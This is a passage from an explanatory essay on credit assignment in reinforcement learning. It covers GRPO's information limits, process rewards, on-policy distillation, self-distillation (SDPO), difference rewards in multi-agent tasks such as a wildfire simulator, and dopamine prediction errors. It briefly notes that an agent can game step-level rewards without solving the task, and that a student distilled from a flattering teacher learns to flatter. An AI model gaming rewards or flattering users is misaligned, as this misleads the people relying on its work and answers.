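bits. That is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50 per cent, and no pass rate gives more. At 1 per cent it is about 0.08. A rare pass is very informative, worth 6.6 bits, but ninety-nine attempts in a hundred are failures, each worth only about 0.015 bits because the agent was going to fail anyway. The same holds at the other end: an agent that passes 99 per cent of the time also gets 0.08 bits per attempt.

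Since GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail, it wastes more attempts as the pass rate falls.

| Pass rate | Average information per attempt | Groups of eight with no update |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 99% |

A single reward gives even less information per token on longer tasks. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that completed about half of the test tasks that take people an hour and a half. He guesses that o3 needed about a million tokens of output for each task, so a single pass or fail at the end provides less than 1 bit per million tokens.

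Training on existing text looks far richer by this measure, because every token is a right answer. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives a maximum of log V bits per token, where V is the vocabulary size, or about 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000. Its author at first accepted Ord's reasoning, but then struggled to reconcile it with how well reinforcement learning kept working on language models.

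Part of the explanation may be that some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in a page of text is about which synonym the writer chose, whereas a pass is about exactly what the developer wants. A model that has read most of the internet may also already know a thousand ways to approach a problem, and picking the best of them takes only about 10 bits. On this view, reinforcement learning selects existing skills more than it adds new ones, so it can achieve a lot with very little information if the model already has the skills.

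Also, H(p) limits only what the agent learns from the reward. When the invoice function from earlier crashes, the assistant may also see an error message that names line 31. If each of the forty lines was equally likely to be at fault, the message gives the assistant log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits, in addition to the fail. Richard Sutton said more generally in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, "We don't just learn from the reward. We learn from all the data." An agent that tries to predict the results of its actions gets a correction from every observation, with or without a reward.

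Whether it uses those observations depends on the algorithm. With plain GRPO, the assistant may use the error message later in the same attempt, but the update doesn't train it to predict the message, so most of those 5.3 bits can go to waste.

### Grading each step

The oldest remedy is to give the agent feedback more often. By grading each step as pass or fail, a process reward model can provide up to twenty bits of feedback on a twenty-step solution. But the agent may learn to earn rewards for individual steps without solving the problem, as it can with the bonus for code that compiles.

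Rewarding an agent for changes in its chance of success reduces that danger. In the interview with Patel, Sutton gives the example of chess, where the agent's goal is to win but it needs to learn from smaller events, such as taking a piece. The agent learns a value function that predicts the final outcome. Taking a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and that increase immediately reinforces the move.

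If the assistant writes a passing invoice function a quarter of the time, its predicted chance of passing starts at 0.25. In a failed attempt, that prediction might rise to 0.7 over the first thirty lines, drop to 0.1 at line 31, and end at 0. These changes add up to −0.25, the final result minus the starting prediction. Whatever route the assistant takes, the total depends only on whether the function passes, so the assistant can't raise it by collecting gains along the way. Line 31 still gets most of the blame, but the split is only as good as the predictions. If the value function misses the fault in line 31, a correct later line gets the blame.

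### On-policy distillation

A stronger model can supply feedback at an even finer grain. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer, and a teacher model then reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token itself. "On-policy" means that the answers come from the student, not the teacher. The signal for each token is

advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

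If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3 (using natural logarithms), and the update makes that token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.8, the advantage is +0.47.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which a student model answers a trick question about how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The student treats it as pure arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher model gives the heaviest penalties to the words that begin the wrong lines of reasoning. It gives the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer follows from the reasoning before it. An outcome reward would have penalised every token equally.

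The post reproduces figures from Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models, which compared the two methods on a student that had already learned to imitate a teacher's answers:

| Training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

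So distillation did better with a tenth of the compute. In its own replication, Thinking Machines raised a student model's score on AIME 2024 from 60 to 70 per cent in about 150 training steps. It estimates that further imitation would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, though it had to extrapolate how much imitation would have been necessary. Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use the method, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026).

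The comparison is too favourable to distillation in one respect, because it starts with a good teacher that somebody had to train. If no better model exists, there is nothing to distil, and a student that matches its teacher perfectly gets no further signal. Outcome rewards can in principle push a model past every existing one.

Thinking Machines also calls the signal "unhackable", since a student can only score well by producing outputs the teacher assigns high probability. This is true in that limited sense, but if the teacher flatters its users, the student will learn to flatter them too. The teacher's training therefore still has to address the question of what people want.

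The method has technical limits too. The usual version credits each token only with its own immediate score. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) explains that this ignores how a token changes the text the student later has to continue. Thinking Machines tried also counting later scores and saw no improvement. Some versions compare more than the one token the student chose, and *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes one that uses the student's 16 most likely tokens at each point. If the right token isn't among them, the student isn't trained towards it. A student therefore needs some grasp of the subject before this kind of teaching helps, much as it must sometimes pass to learn from a pass-or-fail reward.

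### A model that learns from its own error messages

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a stronger teacher. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) relies on the fact that a model is often better at spotting a mistake after it has seen the error message.

First the model answers as usual, and the environment returns some text, such as "division by zero" with a line number. Then the same model recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer, without writing a new one. This time its context includes the feedback, along with a successful attempt at the same problem if it has produced one. A token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the feedback to its probability without it. In one example, the model wrote a function returning the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback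 was "Don't include n." The two sets of probabilities differed mainly on the few tokens that set the end of the range. Training then adjusts the weights to move the model's original probabilities towards those it calculated with the feedback, so that next time it gets the answer right without the hint.

On 131 recent programming-contest problems, SDPO raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent. An improved version of GRPO reached 41.2 per cent, and SDPO matched that score with a quarter as many attempts. Each SDPO training step takes slightly longer because the model has to reread its answers, but this is much faster than writing them.

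Hübotter and colleagues tested whether SDPO's gain comes from what the feedback contains or from aiming it at particular tokens. They averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, which left one number per answer, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, and full SDPO beat both. So the content of an error message helps even when every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and giving tokens different advantages helps further.

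They also tried tasks where the environment returned only a pass or fail, using the model's own successful attempts as feedback on its failures. Across science questions and tool use, with two small models, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6. But after five hours of training, GRPO was ahead in biology by about three points with both models.

SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long on average. In one pair of examples, the GRPO-trained model wrote "Wait" 25 times and wrote that it was going in circles. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that precise credit assignment may explain the difference. This seems plausible, because GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in an answer and so reinforces the filler in a successful answer along with the reasoning.

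Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on very hard questions, which the original model had less than a 3 per cent chance of solving even once in 64 tries. On such questions, a pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from until its first success. SDPO could learn from the error messages of failed attempts, and it needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of finding a solution.

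SDPO relies on the model's own interpretation of the feedback, which biases its advantages. A model that misreads an error message will train itself on the misreading. GRPO's advantages, by contrast, are noisy but on average point towards higher reward. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. When the teacher could change freely along with the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent before training collapsed, compared with 48.8 per cent for a teacher frozen at the start and 50.6 per cent for one held close to its starting point.

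It isn't certain that self-teachers work by finding mistakes. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) tested a related method in which the teacher normally sees the solution to the problem at hand. The experimenters instead showed it the solution to a different problem and told it that this was not a hint. The students still improved on three mathematics competitions, so some of the benefit must come from how a worked solution changes the teacher's general behaviour, not from knowing the answer. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues likewise consider it unclear when the per-token signal helps or hurts.

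### Why the reward still matters

Silver and colleagues would say that the argument so far underrates how much an agent can learn from a simple reward in a rich environment, since the kitchen robot in their example needs no separate reward for seeing or planning. The programming results give them some support, because GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 13 points using only pass-or-fail rewards.

But that model could already solve more than a quarter of the problems. The kitchen argument shows what a robot must be able to do if it keeps the kitchen clean, but not that a robot which starts out unable to see will ever earn enough reward to learn. Singh and colleagues' animals had to open boxes in their world, yet for half their lives the fitness-based reward did nothing to teach them how. A rich environment helps most when a beginner can stumble on partial successes, such as one clean plate.

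Sutton defends reward on different grounds. He told Patel that a language model trained to imitate text has no goal, and that without a goal "there's no right thing to say." Reward supplies a standard, which lets an agent check whether what it has learned, or what people have told it, works. Patel objected that imitation gives a model a sensible starting point, because the model gets some answers right and can then learn from reward. Sutton rejected this because he thinks a starting point has to be an initial belief about some truth, and imitation provides no truth to check that belief against.

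Patel has the stronger argument on the practical question. An agent that never succeeds learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward, and current models get their first successes through imitation. He also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, a skill with so many steps that no one could work it out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed about seal hunting but called such copying a small addition to trial and error.

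Yet in Sutton's own account, only a modest share of an agent's learning comes from reward. His agent has a policy, a value function, a way of perceiving its situation and a model of what its actions lead to. It learns the model from everything it observes, and he describes reward as "a small, crucial part" of that model. He would even add a reward for understanding the environment better, which is close to Schmidhuber's curiosity. But he still insists on reward as the standard for success. SDPO keeps such a standard too. The language model learns mostly from error messages and from rereading its attempts, but a test still determines which attempts count as solutions.

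## One shared reward or separate feedback for each part

SDPO works partly because its feedback differs from token to token. Feedback can also differ between the learning parts of a system. Suppose the coding assistant's planner, coder and tester are separate models. Their developer can send all three a shared pass or fail, or give each one local feedback. A shared reward becomes harder to learn from as the number of parts grows, while local feedback can train every part quickly but still produce parts that work badly together.

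### The other parts as noise

Suppose a team has N parts, and its reward is the sum of their contributions. Each part is still experimenting, so its contribution varies, independently of the others and with a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the team's reward has a variance of N. One part's own choices account for 1 unit of that variance, and the other N − 1 units are noise to a part trying to learn from the reward. Any one part causes a third of the variation in a team of 3, but less than 1 per cent in a team of 101.

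Averaging over many attempts reduces the noise, but larger teams need more attempts. Suppose each of N parts chooses at random between a good option that adds 1 to the team's reward and a bad option that subtracts 1. One part compares the team's average reward after each of its two options. The true difference is 2, but after n attempts with each option, the measured difference has a typical error of √(2(N − 1)/n) because the other parts' choices also vary. A common standard for distinguishing an effect from chance is that it be twice the typical error, which requires n = 2(N − 1). The part therefore needs 8 attempts in total in a team of 3, and 400 in a team of 101. With feedback on its own contribution alone, it would need only two, one with each option.

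All 101 parts can learn from the same 400 attempts, so the number of attempts needed grows only in proportion to N. But this calculation assumes that the parts' contributions add up. If the best code depends on the plan, the coder's best choice keeps changing while the planner learns.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of algorithms called REINFORCE that learn from a shared reward in this way. The units of a network make random choices, the network receives a reward r, and each weight changes by

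Δw = α(r − b)e

Here α is the learning rate and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. The last factor, e, measures how much a small increase in the weight would raise the log-probability of the choice the unit just made. Every weight gets the same reward but has its own e. Williams showed that on average these changes point in the direction that raises the expected reward.

Single updates are much less reliable. When a part chooses badly but the others do well, the reward is above average and the update makes the bad choice more likely. This happens in 25 per cent of the attempts in which a part chose badly in the team of 3, and 46 per cent in the team of 101, where the update is only slightly better than a coin flip. GRPO is a descendant of REINFORCE that uses the group's average reward as b.

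### Learning from the change in total error

Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated the slowdown exactly for a simple network. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network has to learn to match the outputs of another network. They compared three training methods:

- The exact gradient method calculates how each weight affects the error and adjusts each weight accordingly.
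- Node perturbation adds a little random noise to every output and checks whether the total error rose or fell. If it fell, the method changes the weights to move the outputs in the direction of the noise, and if it rose, in the opposite direction. This rule follows from REINFORCE.
- Weight perturbation does the same, but adds the noise to every weight.

Both perturbation methods learn from a single number, the change in total error. The table shows the fastest progress each method can make, with approximate figures for a network with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, a size Werfel and colleagues also simulated.

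| Method | Random quantities | Fall in error per example | With 20 inputs and 25 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | None | 1 ÷ inputs | 5% |
| Node perturbation | 25 outputs | 1 ÷ (inputs × outputs) | 0.2% |
| Weight perturbation | 500 weights | 1 ÷ (inputs² × outputs) | 0.01% |

Node perturbation is 25 times slower than the exact gradient and weight perturbation is 500 times slower, so the slowdown equals the number of quantities that vary at random. Earlier work had put it at the square root of that number, which would be only about 22 for 500 weights. The explanation is the same as for the team of N parts. When 500 weights change at random, only one direction of change reduces the error fastest, and the other 499 add noise. Changing one weight at a time allows larger steps, but the weights must then be changed in turn, so the total time still grows in proportion to their number.

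With a small enough learning rate, all three methods improve at the same pace, because the noise averages out before the weights have moved far. Werfel and colleagues also tried a two-layer network with ten units in each layer. The three learning curves matched at a learning rate of 0.0004. At 0.004 weight perturbation failed to reach a low error, and at 0.04 node perturbation failed too. The methods tie only when the learning rate is so small that exact gradient descent learns far more slowly than it could. The network can learn the same thing from the shared signal, but it takes longer.

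These figures are close to a worst case, in which the inputs vary equally in every direction. The gap shrinks when fewer dimensions of the problem matter. Node perturbation can also keep up with the exact gradient in a very large network with few outputs.

That helps explain how RLHF can train models with billions of weights. A language model makes its random choices when it picks tokens, and its weights stay the same throughout an answer. The noise therefore depends on the number of tokens, which may be hundreds or thousands, rather than the number of weights. Once the algorithm has given each token an advantage, it can use backpropagation to calculate exactly how every weight affected that token's probability. Williams had already shown how to combine REINFORCE with backpropagation.

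### One loss, a different error for every weight

Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, starts from one number, the loss, but gives each weight its own correction. For example, a simple network might multiply its input by one weight and then by a second. If the input is 1 and the weights are 2 and 3, the output is 6. If the target is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.5. Increasing the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, while the same increase in the second raises it by 0.02. Backpropagation multiplies these effects by the output's error of 1, so the corrections are in the ratio 3 to 2. In a larger network, some weights should go up and others down, and backpropagation calculates the direction and size of each correction.

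Parts that share a central objective don't necessarily get the same feedback. Backpropagation needs a formula that connects every weight to the loss. In RLHF that connection breaks when the model picks a token at random, so the reward can be passed back only as a number, without a gradient. It also breaks between a planner, a coder and a tester if they exchange ordinary text. Backpropagation can work out how much each weight in the coder's network contributed to an error, but not whether the error came from the coder or the planner.

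Feedback that each part receives separately can also carry no information beyond the shared reward. Armstrong (2026), in *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal*, describes a hypothetical platform that sends each request to one of several AI providers, which then sends it to one of its models. Only the platform scores the result. If the score is good, the platform raises the share of requests it will send to that provider. The provider sees only the change in its own share, and adjusts the share of the model it used in the same direction. Armstrong proves that, for several standard update rules, every participant that handled the request can recover the platform's exact pass or fail from the change in its own share, however long the chain.

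### Two agents and two sites

Truly local rewards remove the noise, but they can give the agents the wrong goal. Suppose two agents are gathering food and each can visit one site. Site A is worth 3 and site B is worth 2. A second visitor to the same site adds nothing. If each agent is rewarded with the full value of the site it visits, it gets a higher reward at A, whatever the other agent does. Both agents go to A, and the team gets 3 instead of 5. More training won't help, because each agent is already making the best choice under its own reward.

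The difference reward corrects this by paying each agent for what it adds. For agent i, it is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where z is what all the agents did, z₋ᵢ is the same situation without agent i's contribution, and G is the team's result. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, credits this definition to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who published it in 1999. If the first agent is at A, the second gets 3 − 3 = 0 for joining it and 5 − 3 = 2 for going to B.

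| Where the agents go | Team's result | Local rewards | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to A | 3 | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 |
| One to A, one to B | 5 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Both to B | 2 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

The term G(z₋ᵢ) doesn't depend on what agent i does. When agent i changes its action, its difference reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the team's result, so the agent can't gain at the team's expense. A shared reward has the same property. The second agent would get 3 for choosing A and 5 for choosing B, again a gap of 2. But the difference reward contains less noise. In the team of N parts, subtracting the result without part i leaves only part i's contribution and removes the other N − 1 units of variance.

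It doesn't solve every coordination problem. When both agents are at A, each would gain by moving to B. If both move at once, they end up together at B, and the team gets 2. They have to take turns or act somewhat randomly to separate.

Tasks that need several agents at once cause a different problem. Suppose lifting a box takes three robots and only two have arrived. Removing either one doesn't change the team's result, so neither gets credit for being in the right place. Moghaddasi describes a variant called D++ that adds imaginary copies of a robot and measures how the team's result changes. A robot waiting at the box can then get credit, because one more like it would complete the lift.

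### What a difference reward costs

The term G(z₋ᵢ) describes something that didn't happen, so someone has to simulate or estimate it. Tumer and Adrian Agogino did this for air traffic by running their simulator once more for each agent, so a thousand agents would need a thousand extra runs. The method also requires a simulator that can return to any earlier moment, and a company has no such way to rerun last quarter without one of its employees.

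The method also needs G, a measure of success for the whole team. If the test suite for the invoice function misses a security flaw, the coder's difference reward will miss it too. A difference reward divides credit more precisely under a given objective, but it can't correct flaws in that objective.

### Four ways to train a firefighting team

Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator, FLARE, can replay any moment of a fire, so it can calculate difference rewards directly. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire that spreads randomly across a 64-by-64 grid for up to 100 steps. Each agent sees the area around it and a rough summary of the whole fire, then chooses one of 20 combinations of a movement and a way to suppress the fire.

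Moghaddasi trained the teams with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, using four kinds of feedback. Each kind had eight training runs of about three million agent steps, followed by a test on thirty new fires. The burn score is the average burning time per cell, up to a cap, so lower is better.

| Feedback | What determines an agent's credit | Burn score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | How much the whole fire grew in that step | 26.6% |
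| Local reward | How many cells it treated on or next to burning cells | 24.7% |
| Difference reward | How much burning its treatment prevented in that step | 20.9% |
| Learned credit | A network's estimate of how its action compared with its alternatives | 27.0% |

When Moghaddasi paired the runs by random seed, the local reward beat the shared reward in all eight pairs, and the difference reward beat both in all eight. The gap grew when ground crews had to carry and refill their water and could start firelines from burned ground. In those runs, the burn scores were 21.2 per cent with the shared reward, 17.5 with the local reward and 11.3 with the difference reward.

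The local reward has the same fault as the reward in the two-site example. It gives two crews full credit for wetting the same cell, and it rewards work near the fire even if that work saves nothing. The difference reward gives credit only for burning that a treatment prevents. But it covers only one step, so a fireline gets no direct credit for the spread it blocks later.

When replaying a step, Moghaddasi used the same randomness in fire spread for both versions, so that only the agent's treatment differed. In a test under earlier rules, using different randomness for each version made the variance of the credit 934 times larger and made 46.9 per cent of the credits negative, even though treating a cell can never make the simulated fire worse.

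The learned credit came from a critic, a network that predicts the team's return for each action an agent could take. An agent's credit is the prediction for the action it chose minus the average prediction for all its options, weighted by how likely it was to choose each one. This method, called COMA, should take much less computation than replaying the fire. The four critics that Moghaddasi examined predicted the team's return well, explaining more than 90 per cent of its variation. Yet the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large. At earlier moments in the fire, with more replays for comparison, it was 20 to 42 times too large. The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft.

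A critic can predict the outcome mainly from the state of the fire and learn little about what one crew adds. It is also trained only on the result of the action the crew took, so it has to estimate the results of the other nineteen actions. Half of the learned-credit runs ended with policies that had stopped changing, but fixing this didn't make the method better than the shared reward. The same caution applies to the value function that PPO trains for language models, which can predict that an answer will pass without identifying which token helped.

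### Counting only the rewards an agent can affect

Replays are unnecessary if the team's result is the sum of individual agents' rewards. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) starts from this case. Agents that learn from the full sum face the noise problem, but an agent that learns only from its own reward ignores how its actions affect others. The paper's method counts another agent's rewards toward an action only from the first moment the action could have affected them.

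To find that moment, they use a dependence graph, which has a link from agent j to agent i whenever j can influence what happens to i next. The meeting time Tⱼᵢ is the number of steps before j's influence can reach i, directly or through other agents. The credit for j's current action is then

Σᵢ Σ_{k ≥ Tⱼᵢ} γᵏ rᵢ(k)

where rᵢ(k) is agent i's reward k steps from now. An agent's meeting time with itself is 0, so all of its own rewards count. Suppose a warehouse robot can't affect another robot at the far end of the building for at least 20 steps. Whatever the distant robot earns before then is pure noise for judging the first robot's current move, so the method leaves it out. Doing so doesn't change the average update, because the move couldn't have changed those rewards.

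The benefit depends on how closely the agents interact. Le and Ta calculate how many samples are enough to guarantee a given quality of learning. Their method reduces this number by a factor of N when the N agents never affect one another, which matches the earlier noise calculation, but does not reduce it when every agent can immediately affect every other.

Usually nobody knows the graph in advance, so the method has to learn it. One network predicts agent j's action from j's situation alone. A second network also receives agent i's situation before and after the action. If this extra information reduces the uncertainty about j's action by more than 10 per cent, the method takes this as a sign that the action affected agent i and draws a link between the two agents.

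Le and Ta tested learned graphs in six scenarios of a foraging game. With IPPO, in which each agent learns independently, the average score was 0.66 with local rewards, 0.68 with the shared reward and 0.89 with the graph. With MAPPO, whose critic gets more information about the team's situation during training, the corresponding scores were 0.58, 0.77 and 0.85. The method brought no improvement on SMAClite, a battle game. Le and Ta note that their method assumes each agent can identify from its own situation which others might affect it, and that it detects influence only through actions. It can miss when an agent matters because of its position.

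Some teams of agents receive only one result at the end, such as a win or a loss. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2026) trains a reward model to predict which of two complete games ended better, much as an RLHF reward model learns which of two replies people prefer. The model's score is a weighted sum with one term per agent, and each agent learns from its own term. On average, this method beat those it was compared with in all nine scenarios of the battle game SMACv2, in four robot-control tasks and in two of three SMAClite scenarios.

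If each agent makes only one decision, learning from the separate terms provably gives the same average update as learning from the team's score. The two updates can differ when agents make several decisions, because one agent's action changes the situations that others face. The proof also applies to the learned score rather than the actual result. If the reward model's score doesn't reflect what wins games, each agent can receive a clear signal to do the wrong thing.

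### The bucket brigade

Agents can also divide credit by paying one another. In the computer scientist John Holland's bucket brigade, simple rules bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it and collects any outside reward its own action earns. A rule that creates a profitable opportunity for the next one can therefore earn more than it paid, even if it never receives an outside reward.

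Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, revived the idea for language models. At every turn each agent bids a number, and the highest bidder acts. Its bid is also the share of the later value that it passes back to the previous agent. If bₜ is the winning bid at turn t and rₜ the outside reward, then the value at turn t and the credit the agent keeps are

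vₜ = rₜ + bₜ₊₁vₜ₊₁

creditₜ = (1 − bₜ)vₜ

Suppose a logger, a miner and a smith act in that order to make a tool, and the smith's last step earns a reward of 10.

| Agent | Bid | Value at its turn | Keeps | Passes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Miner | 0.6 | 8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Logger | 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

No agent acted before the logger, so the method discards the final 2.4. A higher bid makes an agent more likely to act but leaves it a smaller share. Shares also shrink quickly over long chains. If every bid is 0.8, only about 1 per cent of a reward reaches the agent that acted 20 turns earlier, and that agent must pass most of that on.

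Local credit trains the agents' actions but not their bids. When two agents want the same turn, the training procedure returns to that moment, lets the runner-up act instead, and plays the episode to the end. It then reinforces whichever bid led to the higher total reward for the team. In an ordinary market, the agents would learn to bid by maximising their own income.

Xu, Qi and colleagues compared swarms of three agents, each with a different speciality, to a single model trained with REINFORCE, using the same amount of training compute. On new problems, the swarms scored 41.5 to the single model's 20.3 in making an iron pickaxe in Minecraft, and 1.23 to its 0.52 in robot navigation. The swarms answered 21 per cent of research questions correctly, compared with 9 per cent for the single model.

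A swarm of specialists differs from a single model in many ways, so the experiments that changed one component are better evidence about credit. In training, the full Minecraft swarm reached a reward of about 42. It reached about 31 when random numbers replaced the bids in the credit formula, and about 15 when the agents took turns and learned from ordinary discounted rewards. This suggests that choosing which agent acts mattered at least as much as dividing the reward well.

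### When each kind of signal won

Purely local rewards worked better than the shared reward in the wildfire experiment but worse in foraging with MAPPO. Le and Ta offer an explanation based on two foraging scenarios. Local rewards led to faster learning, especially with many agents, but agents that had to cooperate could settle on a poor strategy. The shared reward led to a good strategy in both scenarios, but more slowly. In the wildfire, a crew can usually do something useful on its own, so the choice that maximizes its own reward is often close to the best one for the group.

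Team size matters too, even when feedback is written. In *LangMARL*, Yao, Da and colleagues (2026) gave each language-model agent its own written critique, used it to revise that agent's instructions, and compared this with methods that don't assign credit to individual agents. One test was Pistonball, a game in which a row of pistons moves a ball. With 10 agents, LangMARL scored 37.2 and the best alternative 33.5. With 20 agents, the scores were 22.9 and 14.3. Both scores fell as the team grew, but the advantage of individual critiques more than doubled.

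Assigning credit more finely can also do harm. In *AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a language model with frozen weights managed a portfolio of ten stocks. The system learned which way of consulting its memory of past episodes worked best, using 140 episodes for training and 28 for the final test. The simplest version turned each episode's result into a number between 0 and 1 and used it unchanged. Two others tried to estimate each module's credit, using counterfactual estimates or a language model's judgement.

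Using the unchanged result worked best, with an average Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 2.13 over five runs. The counterfactual method reached only 1.04, below the 1.35 of an agent with no memory. The paper reports 1.49 for the language model's judgement in one place and 1.37 in another. A simple rule that favours recently rising stocks scored 1.44.

The study is weak evidence for sharing one reward among many learners, because in its main version only the choice of memory strategy was learned. It also had only five runs and 28 test episodes, so luck could easily have affected the results. But it shows how estimated credit can go wrong. Stock returns are so noisy that trying to separate one module's effect may add more error than it removes. COMA's critics in the wildfire experiment had far more data and still did not improve on the shared reward.

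Mixed signals, which give each agent its own feedback but tie it to the team's goal, outperformed the alternatives when there was a reliable way to connect the two. In the wildfire case, this was an exact replay, and in the foraging case, it was a usable map of which agents affect which others. Without such a connection, a developer with three parts and a few hundred noisy attempts may do better to give every part the same pass-or-fail signal. With a hundred parts, a shared signal could require hundreds of attempts just to tell one part's good option from its bad one.

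## Teaching signals in the brain

The classical theory holds that one shared signal trains many parts of the brain. That signal is dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release across large areas of the forebrain. Newer recordings show that dopamine neurons differ from one another. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes also thinks the brain uses many other training signals, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that a single reward would be enough for a machine. Whether his conclusion follows depends on what the different signals do.

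### One prediction error for the whole brain

On the classical account, dopamine neurons broadcast a reward prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things have turned out than the animal expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the return the animal expects from situation s, r is the reward it receives on moving to the next situation, s′, and γ is the discount factor. V(s) then changes by αδ, where α is the learning rate. This method is called temporal-difference (TD) learning.

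Suppose a tone always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, α is 0.5 and there is no discounting. The animal can't tell when the next tone will come, so we can treat the value of waiting for it as 0.

| Trial | Value of the tone | Error at the tone | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
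| After many trials, but no juice comes | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With practice, the prediction error moves from the juice to the tone that predicts it. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reviews recordings from single neurons in awake monkeys, which responded to the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) reports that monkeys' dopamine responses closely matched the calculated error in a later task with several steps.

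Researchers had other reasons to expect dopamine to carry a single number. An animal choosing between food and water needs a common scale to compare them. One dopamine neuron branches through about a cubic millimetre of the striatum, a region that helps select actions, so it can't easily send separate signals to individual cells. The classical dopamine signal works much like the shared reward in REINFORCE, with V(s) as the baseline.

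### Different neurons, one total

An experiment with mice found that individual dopamine neurons can carry different signals. The mice ran down a corridor in a virtual-reality maze, where towers appeared on the left and right, and earned a reward by turning towards the side with more towers. Researchers imaged the neurons through a microscope. The neurons responded to the reward in much the same way, but during the run some responded to the mouse's position, while others responded to the direction it faced or the towers on one side.

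The vector prediction-error model explains both findings. It assumes that the brain describes a situation by many features, such as position or the number of towers on the left, and that the situation's value is a weighted sum of them. In the simplest version, each of N dopamine neurons handles one feature φᵢ with weight wᵢ:

δᵢ = r/N + γwᵢφᵢ(s′) − wᵢφᵢ(s)

These errors sum to the classical δ. Suppose there are two neurons and the value just before the outcome is 0.8, with 0.3 from neuron A's feature and 0.5 from neuron B's. If a reward of 1 arrives and the trial ends, A's error is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and B's is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Without the reward, the errors would be −0.3 and −0.5. The reward raises both errors by 0.5, even though each neuron follows a different feature during the run.

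If the model is right, a neuron's response to a tower reflects a prediction error, which depends on how the tower changes the chance of a correct choice. A tower raises that chance if it appears on the side that is already ahead and lowers it otherwise. In the mice, tower-sensitive neurons responded much more strongly to towers on the leading side, as they should if they signal a prediction error. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) reports further visual responses that fit the model, but notes that they could come from the superior colliculus, a separate visual area, instead of the circuit the model describes.

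If dopamine from different neurons mixes when it reaches the striatum, their varied signals produce exactly the same learning as a uniform signal would. Versions of the model that keep the signals separate can learn more efficiently in some situations.

### Predictions for different regions and times

Other differences between neurons are harder to add up into one total. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, recorded 52 single neurons in mice that had learned to expect a reward after a tone. Sixteen responded to the reward, 9 to the tone, 17 to licking and 8 to other movement, with some neurons in more than one group. The other 20 fit none of these groups.

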